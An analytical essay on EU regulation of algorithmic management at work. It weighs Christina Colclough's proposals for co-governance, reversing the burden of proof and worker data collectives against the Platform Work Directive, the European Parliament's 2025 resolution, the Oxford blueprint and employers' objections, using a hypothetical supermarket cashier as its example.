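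Some of their interviewees had won concrete results through collective bargaining. The Communication Workers Union accepted a scanning system at Royal Mail on condition that the data would not be linked to pay. An official from the same union still wanted legislation, because British collective agreements aren't legally binding and employers can abandon them. The researchers chose interviewees partly from their own contacts, in a country with weak labour law, so the findings may not apply to Denmark or Germany.

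Colclough's 2020 essays contain part of an answer to this criticism, although she wrote them before it appeared. She saw individual rights as a basis for collective action. She pointed out that a union can coordinate access requests from everyone in a company and have experts analyse the replies. For example, if a hundred cashiers asked for their scores in the same week, they could find out whether the software marked down part-timers. Gaudio and Nogarede report that UNI Global Union and noyb later coordinated requests by Amazon warehouse workers in several EU countries.

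The workers' data collective would make such pooling permanent. Members would contribute their employment records, their logs from apps such as WeClock and, until the law bans such inferences, what their employers have inferred about them. The collective's statutes would set out its purposes and what it would never allow, such as access by union-busting firms. Colclough suggests that credit unions could run these collectives, because they already look after their members' money and data. By her figures, credit unions have over 100 million members in the United States and about 6 million in Europe, so the idea seems better suited to the United States.

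A collective would also need lawyers, analysts, secure systems and enough members to represent the workforce fairly. A union with all of that could probably bargain over the software directly, which is close to Dencik's point. Pooled data can expose an unfair rota without giving anyone the power to change it. For that power, Colclough relies on co-governance, which she wants to be mandatory. She has a weaker answer to the charge that taking part makes the software seem legitimate. Her proposed right to reject a tool would help, but unions would first have to win that right.

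### What the Platform Work Directive adds

Colclough's two essays predate the Platform Work Directive, which the Commission proposed in December 2021, but the directive meets several of the demands she made in them. Its chapter on algorithmic management (Articles 7 to 15) builds on the GDPR at most stages of the data life cycle.

| Stage | What the GDPR gives all workers | What the directive adds for platform work |
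|---|---|---|
| Collection | Notice of what the employer collects; consultation on impact assessments "where appropriate" | No collection while a person is neither working nor offering to work; no processing of private conversations; mandatory consultation on impact assessments, which representatives must receive |
| Analysis | Access to one's own scores; limits on decisions that software makes alone | No inferring of emotions, health or union membership; no predicting whether someone will join a union or a strike; explanations even where software only supported a decision |
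| Storage | Limits on retention and on transfers outside the EU | No separate storage rules |
| Off-boarding | Names of recipients on request; no ban on sale | Notice of recipients and transfers without a request; a right to take ratings and reviews elsewhere; still no ban on sale |

The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone. The platform must give written reasons and, if the person asks for a review, reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

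Articles 10 and 13 of the directive resemble Colclough's co-governance. A platform must inform and consult workers' representatives before it introduces an automated system or changes it substantially. It must also involve them in evaluating the effects of the system's decisions at least every two years. The representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. The expert can help make up for the lack of technical knowledge that Colclough sees among unions as well as managers. However, the directive doesn't give representatives a veto.

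Self-employed couriers have most of the individual rights, but the rules on consultation and paid experts cover only workers with an employment relationship. The directive makes that relationship easier to establish. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the directive presumes people are employees if the platform controls their work, and the company has to prove otherwise.

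The supermarket's cashier has none of these rights, even if her reliability score works much like a courier's. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Gaudio and Nogarede cite a 2024 survey which found that algorithmic management influenced the work of 42.3 per cent of all EU workers, and they call the difference in protection unjustified. The difference has a historical explanation, since the best-known disputes over automated dismissal involved platforms, and they still do. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

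Even platform workers will have to wait in most countries. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had written the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had partly complied. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law when they implement the directive (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

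On deadline day, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It can take those that don't to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing a whistleblower directive late. Such cases take years, and in the meantime a courier in a country without the necessary law generally can't enforce the platform work directive against a private platform and has to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

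## The separate workplace law she wants, and the case for and against it

Colclough wants a separate law on software at work that would cover the supermarket's cashier. Couriers in Germany and Denmark are still waiting for rights they are due under an existing directive, but no such directive covers the cashier.

In her October 2020 essay, Colclough relied mainly on collective agreements to win rights over data, although very few agreements then mentioned the subject. She also proposed a public regulator to audit workers' data collectives, settle disputes inside them and enforce the law. She considered the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, its "natural home". In a later article, from about 2024, she wanted the EU to "table a regulation of AI at Work", in line with a resolution of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

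She defines AI there as any data-driven or algorithmic system that processes workers' data and affects their jobs, conditions or rights. This definition would cover a simple rule-based rota program, which may not count as AI under the AI Act. The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point to the same gap in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*.

Colclough may mean "regulation" only in the everyday sense. The EU treaties let lawmakers set minimum standards for working conditions through directives, so a regulation in the strict sense would need another legal basis, such as data protection. In *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action*, the ETUC asks for directives, including one on AI at work.

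### Co-governance as a legal duty

Suppose the cashier misses four shifts with flu. The software lowers her reliability score, and her hours fall from 30 a week to 18. Her shop steward may first hear of the score when she complains. Colclough wants the law to require co-governance, which would let workers or their representatives negotiate limits on what data the software uses, what it infers and what it is used for. Under such a law, the steward could have pressed from the start for sick leave not to count against anyone. The supermarket would also have had to learn how the score worked to answer the steward's questions.

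Colclough doesn't say in her article what happens if the two sides disagree. In Germany, a conciliation board can impose a settlement in a dispute over monitoring technology. Under the EU's general directive on informing and consulting employees, the employer listens and then decides. If co-governance required only this, the supermarket could listen to the steward and keep penalising sick leave. Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining over a system's introduction and design, because workers who hear about it shortly before installation have no real influence.

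Colclough argues that companies would benefit too. Citing an OECD report, she says workplaces that consult workers about new technology report the best effects on productivity and working conditions. This fits the OECD's early 2022 surveys of about 5,300 workers and 2,000 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. In *AI and work*, the OECD says more cautiously that training and consultation are "associated with better outcomes for workers".

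This association could have several causes. Firms that consult workers may be better run, or may choose gentler software. Workers who trust their managers may view any new technology more favorably. The surveys also do not show what happens when a law forces an unwilling employer to consult workers, as Colclough's rule would.

Milanez came closer to testing cause and effect in *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, an OECD paper on a laboratory experiment with workers in three German manufacturing firms. Milanez varied a simulated management system in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Aloisi and De Stefano present this as proof that consultation did preserve the gains, but Milanez reports only what the participants believed.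 Milanez also calls for larger studies in other sectors and countries.

Adams-Prassl's *Regulating AI at Work*, a policy blueprint from the University of Oxford, describes how the British telecoms company BT used input from its repair workers to build an algorithm that assigns their jobs. BT made the savings it had hoped for, and the workers kept a say in their schedules.

The OECD later surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about algorithmic management. According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement by TUAC, the unions' advisory committee to the OECD, 63 per cent of firms claimed to consult workers, but they mostly consulted managers. The managers' most common worry was unclear accountability when a tool makes a wrong decision, which is better evidence of managerial fuzz than Colclough's own anecdotes.

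### Who has to prove harm

If the cashier went to court today, she would normally have to prove that the software had violated her rights, but the supermarket and its vendor hold most of the evidence. Colclough wants the employer to prove instead that the system caused no harm or violation. She says this would also make employers understand the systems they use.

EU discrimination law already puts part of the burden of proof on employers. A claimant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. In 1989 the Court of Justice applied this approach to an opaque pay system at the Danish company Danfoss. If a woman showed that women in a fairly large group earned less than men on average, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. A union could pool its members' reliability scores to look for a similar pattern.

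The approach has also worked against an algorithm. In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's ranking of couriers discriminated against those who went on strike. The ranking treated late cancellations the same whatever the reason, and Deliveroo failed to rebut the unions' case. Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, a barrister who worked on the Oxford project, considers European equality law "remarkably robust" against algorithms and thinks lawmakers should reinforce it rather than reform it.

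The cashier could use these rules if the score penalised absences linked to pregnancy or disability. They probably wouldn't help her if it penalised four days off with flu, because EU law doesn't treat ordinary illness as a ground of discrimination. Colclough's principle would cover her, since it applies to any violation of workers' rights.

Colclough seems to drop the requirement that a claimant first present some evidence. She writes that it should "never be down to the workers" to prove a violation. Taken literally, this would let a cashier who lost a single shift allege harm and leave the supermarket to disprove it. A workable law would probably keep some threshold. The cashier might have to show that software influenced the rota and that her hours fell sharply before the supermarket had to justify the cut.

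Even a limited change would be hard to pass. In 2022 the Commission proposed a rebuttable presumption to help people claim damages for harm from AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Freedom from algorithmic manipulation

Colclough admits that her third principle, a right to be free from algorithmic manipulation, "might seem abstract at first". The AI Act already bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm.

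Colclough uses the word much more broadly. She calls inferences about workers "in essence" manipulative because they are opaque and yet affect who gets hired, promoted or dismissed. By that standard the reliability score manipulates the cashier, though not in the ordinary sense, since she loses hours because of it without it influencing any choice she makes. An app that kept offering her "gold status" for two more late shifts would be a clearer case of manipulation. Colclough's definition would also cover useful inferences, such as a prediction that a third late shift in a row would exhaust the cashier.

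She extends the principle to an "ultimate right to reject AI systems at work", but later in the same article describes it as "the right to say no if our rights are violated", which is much narrower. If every worker could reject any system, one cashier could demand a rota made by hand while forty colleagues stayed on the software. If the cashier's refusal applied to the whole shop, one person would be deciding for everyone. A collective veto would avoid this problem, but Colclough doesn't specify who would hold the right.

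A right that depends on a violation is easier to put into law. Aloisi and De Stefano propose something similar, a duty on employers to suspend harmful systems.

The clearest part of the principle comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of the data economy, who wants to ban the trade in predictions about people's behaviour. Lawmakers would not need to agree on what manipulation means before banning the supermarket and its vendor from selling reliability scores.

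### How many workers a new law would cover

*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's research service, compares the main surveys. One estimate puts the EU average at 42.3 per cent of workers, with national figures from 27 per cent in Greece to 70 per cent in Denmark. The EU average was 51.3 per cent in a Eurobarometer poll, while a survey of workplaces found that only 14.5 per cent of firms used such systems. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the researchers advise caution.

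A more recent survey, the October 2026 Eurobarometer that Aloisi and De Stefano cite, found that 42 per cent of small and medium-sized companies used AI or algorithmic management. Its similarity to the figure for workers is a coincidence, because it counts companies and includes AI that isn't used to manage workers.

De Micheli and colleagues estimate that the share of affected workers could rise to 55.5 per cent in the medium term. Their model predicts that, without new policy, this would slightly increase stress and measurably worsen work-life balance, autonomy and rest. These effects are less dramatic than Colclough's phrase "commodification of work and workers" suggests, but they would affect a large part of the workforce.

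### What Parliament and the Oxford blueprint propose

Some of Colclough's demands also appear in official and academic proposals. De Micheli and colleagues criticise the AI Act's "market-oriented design" for overlooking the imbalance of power at work, which is close to her central complaint. They compare a non-binding recommendation, amendments to existing directives and a new law on algorithmic management. They expect a recommendation to do little for workers. Amending existing directives would create costs even for firms that don't use algorithmic management, so a new law would probably be cheaper and clearer.

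On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a proposal covering every worker and employer in the EU. Its *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) would give the cashier a written description of the system and an explanation of any decision it substantially influenced, including her rota. If she thought the decision infringed her rights, she could ask for a review. If the review found an infringement, the supermarket would have to put it right and pay adequate compensation for any damage.

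Only a human could dismiss or discipline a cashier or change her pay. Parliament did not include scheduling on that list, though a cashier paid by the hour could argue that cutting her hours changes her pay.

Adams-Prassl's blueprint, published in June 2026, goes further in some respects. Employers could no longer justify algorithmic management by workers' consent or by their own legitimate interests. They would have to show, for example, that a system was strictly necessary for the employment contract. A supermarket can employ a cashier without a reliability score, so this rule might end the score. Workers' representatives could also receive machine-readable data on individual workers who consent, which would give Colclough's data collectives a steady supply of data.

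| Colclough's demand | European Parliament | Adams-Prassl |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory co-governance | Consultation on new systems and on updates that directly affect pay, tasks, evaluation or hours | Consultation as a minimum, more where national law already gives it; yearly impact assessments that include representatives' views |
| Employer must prove there was no harm | No, but workers would have access to evidence in legal proceedings | No, but representatives could bring collective claims |
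| Right to reject a system | No, but the employer may have to change or stop a system that infringed a worker's rights | No, but a ban on monitoring for emotional or psychological manipulation |
| No trade in predictions about workers | A ban on selling certain data, such as emotional states or predictions of union activity | No general ban on sale, but fewer legal grounds for using the data |

Parliament's version of consultation would require employers to discuss the introduction of such a system with a view to reaching an agreement, because it would classify this as a decision likely to change work organisation substantially under the existing consultation directive. Employers could still go ahead without an agreement, and the directive exempts small firms. Colclough's co-governance would need a further rule for resolving deadlock, which neither proposal includes. Zoe Adams and Johanna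 Wenckebach, writing for the Oxford project, come closer to her position by arguing for extensive co-determination rights.

### The employers' case

Employers' organisations oppose a new law. BusinessEurope (2026), their main European federation, lists ten EU laws that already apply to AI at work and asks for a guide to them instead. *AI at work* (2026), by the German employers' confederation BDA, describes where a new law would overlap with existing ones. The EU's directive on safety at work, for instance, already requires employers to consult workers when they plan and introduce new technology.

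De Micheli and colleagues found that EU labour law doesn't clearly require employers to disclose algorithmic management systems, or expressly require them to consult workers about introducing these systems. If existing law does already require consultation, spelling this out should add little to employers' burden, yet BDA also calls Parliament's measures "practically impossible" to implement. Both statements could be true if the burden lay in the details, such as explaining individual decisions.

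Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, makes the stronger objection that a broad law could burden software that harms nobody. Large industrial companies have drawn up shift schedules by computer for decades. Parliament borrowed its definition from the Platform Work Directive, which covers systems that merely support decisions about working time, so an ordinary rota program could fall under it. Colclough's definition is at least as broad. Parliament responds by making the duties proportionate to the size of the employer, the technology and the risk. The supermarket might then need only a short notice for a program that matches staff to opening hours, but a full assessment for one that scores staff.

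BDA also argues that the effects of the Platform Work Directive are not yet foreseeable. This is a serious objection, since most countries missed the deadline and nobody can know yet whether the directive's consultation rules work. But waiting for that evidence would leave cashiers without similar rights for several more years.

BusinessEurope warns that new rules would slow the spread of AI and widen Europe's productivity gap. BDA cites a survey in which 85 per cent of German companies called data protection the biggest obstacle to using AI. The survey measures companies' opinions of the law, not its effect on output. De Micheli and colleagues found that unionised workplaces often have more algorithmic management, and Denmark, where unions are strong, has the highest share of affected workers. This doesn't prove that unions encourage such software, because large firms are more likely to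 use it and usually more likely to have unions. But it does weaken the argument that a strong workers' voice keeps the technology out.

Both employers' groups prefer collective agreements, which can suit a particular industry and respect national bargaining traditions. Those traditions can conflict with EU law. Denmark, where unions and employers set wages themselves, asked the Court of Justice to overturn the EU's minimum wage directive, but in November 2025 the court upheld most of it. Parliament's resolution would let countries, unions and employers keep or agree on better terms. Collective agreements do little for a cashier whose employer has never signed one, so a legal minimum matters most for workers like her.

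### The Commission's response

Parliament cannot propose EU laws, so its resolution was a request. The Commission replied on 10 March 2026, repeating its commitment to answer such requests "with a legislative act", pending consultation with unions and employers. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026), the Commission also stressed enforcing and clarifying existing law, with "targeted complementary measures" only where necessary. A parliamentary source called the reply "real doublespeak".

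The Commission plans to address algorithmic management through the Quality Jobs Act, which it also wants to cover health and safety, subcontracting, the green and digital transitions, and enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), published on 20 July, lists more transparent and "human-centred" decisions and protection from excessive monitoring as the aims for algorithmic management. Those aims are closer to Parliament's request than to Colclough's demand for joint control.

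The ETUC replied that the Commission had chosen the right issues but was not ambitious enough, and that only binding legislation would be enough. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Pape (2026) cautioned that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas. In late August it was still unclear whether the package would be a single directive or several laws (Angene, 2026, *The EU Quality Jobs Act*).

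On 30 November 2026 Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for jobs, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, the cashier would get her new rights around the end of 2031.
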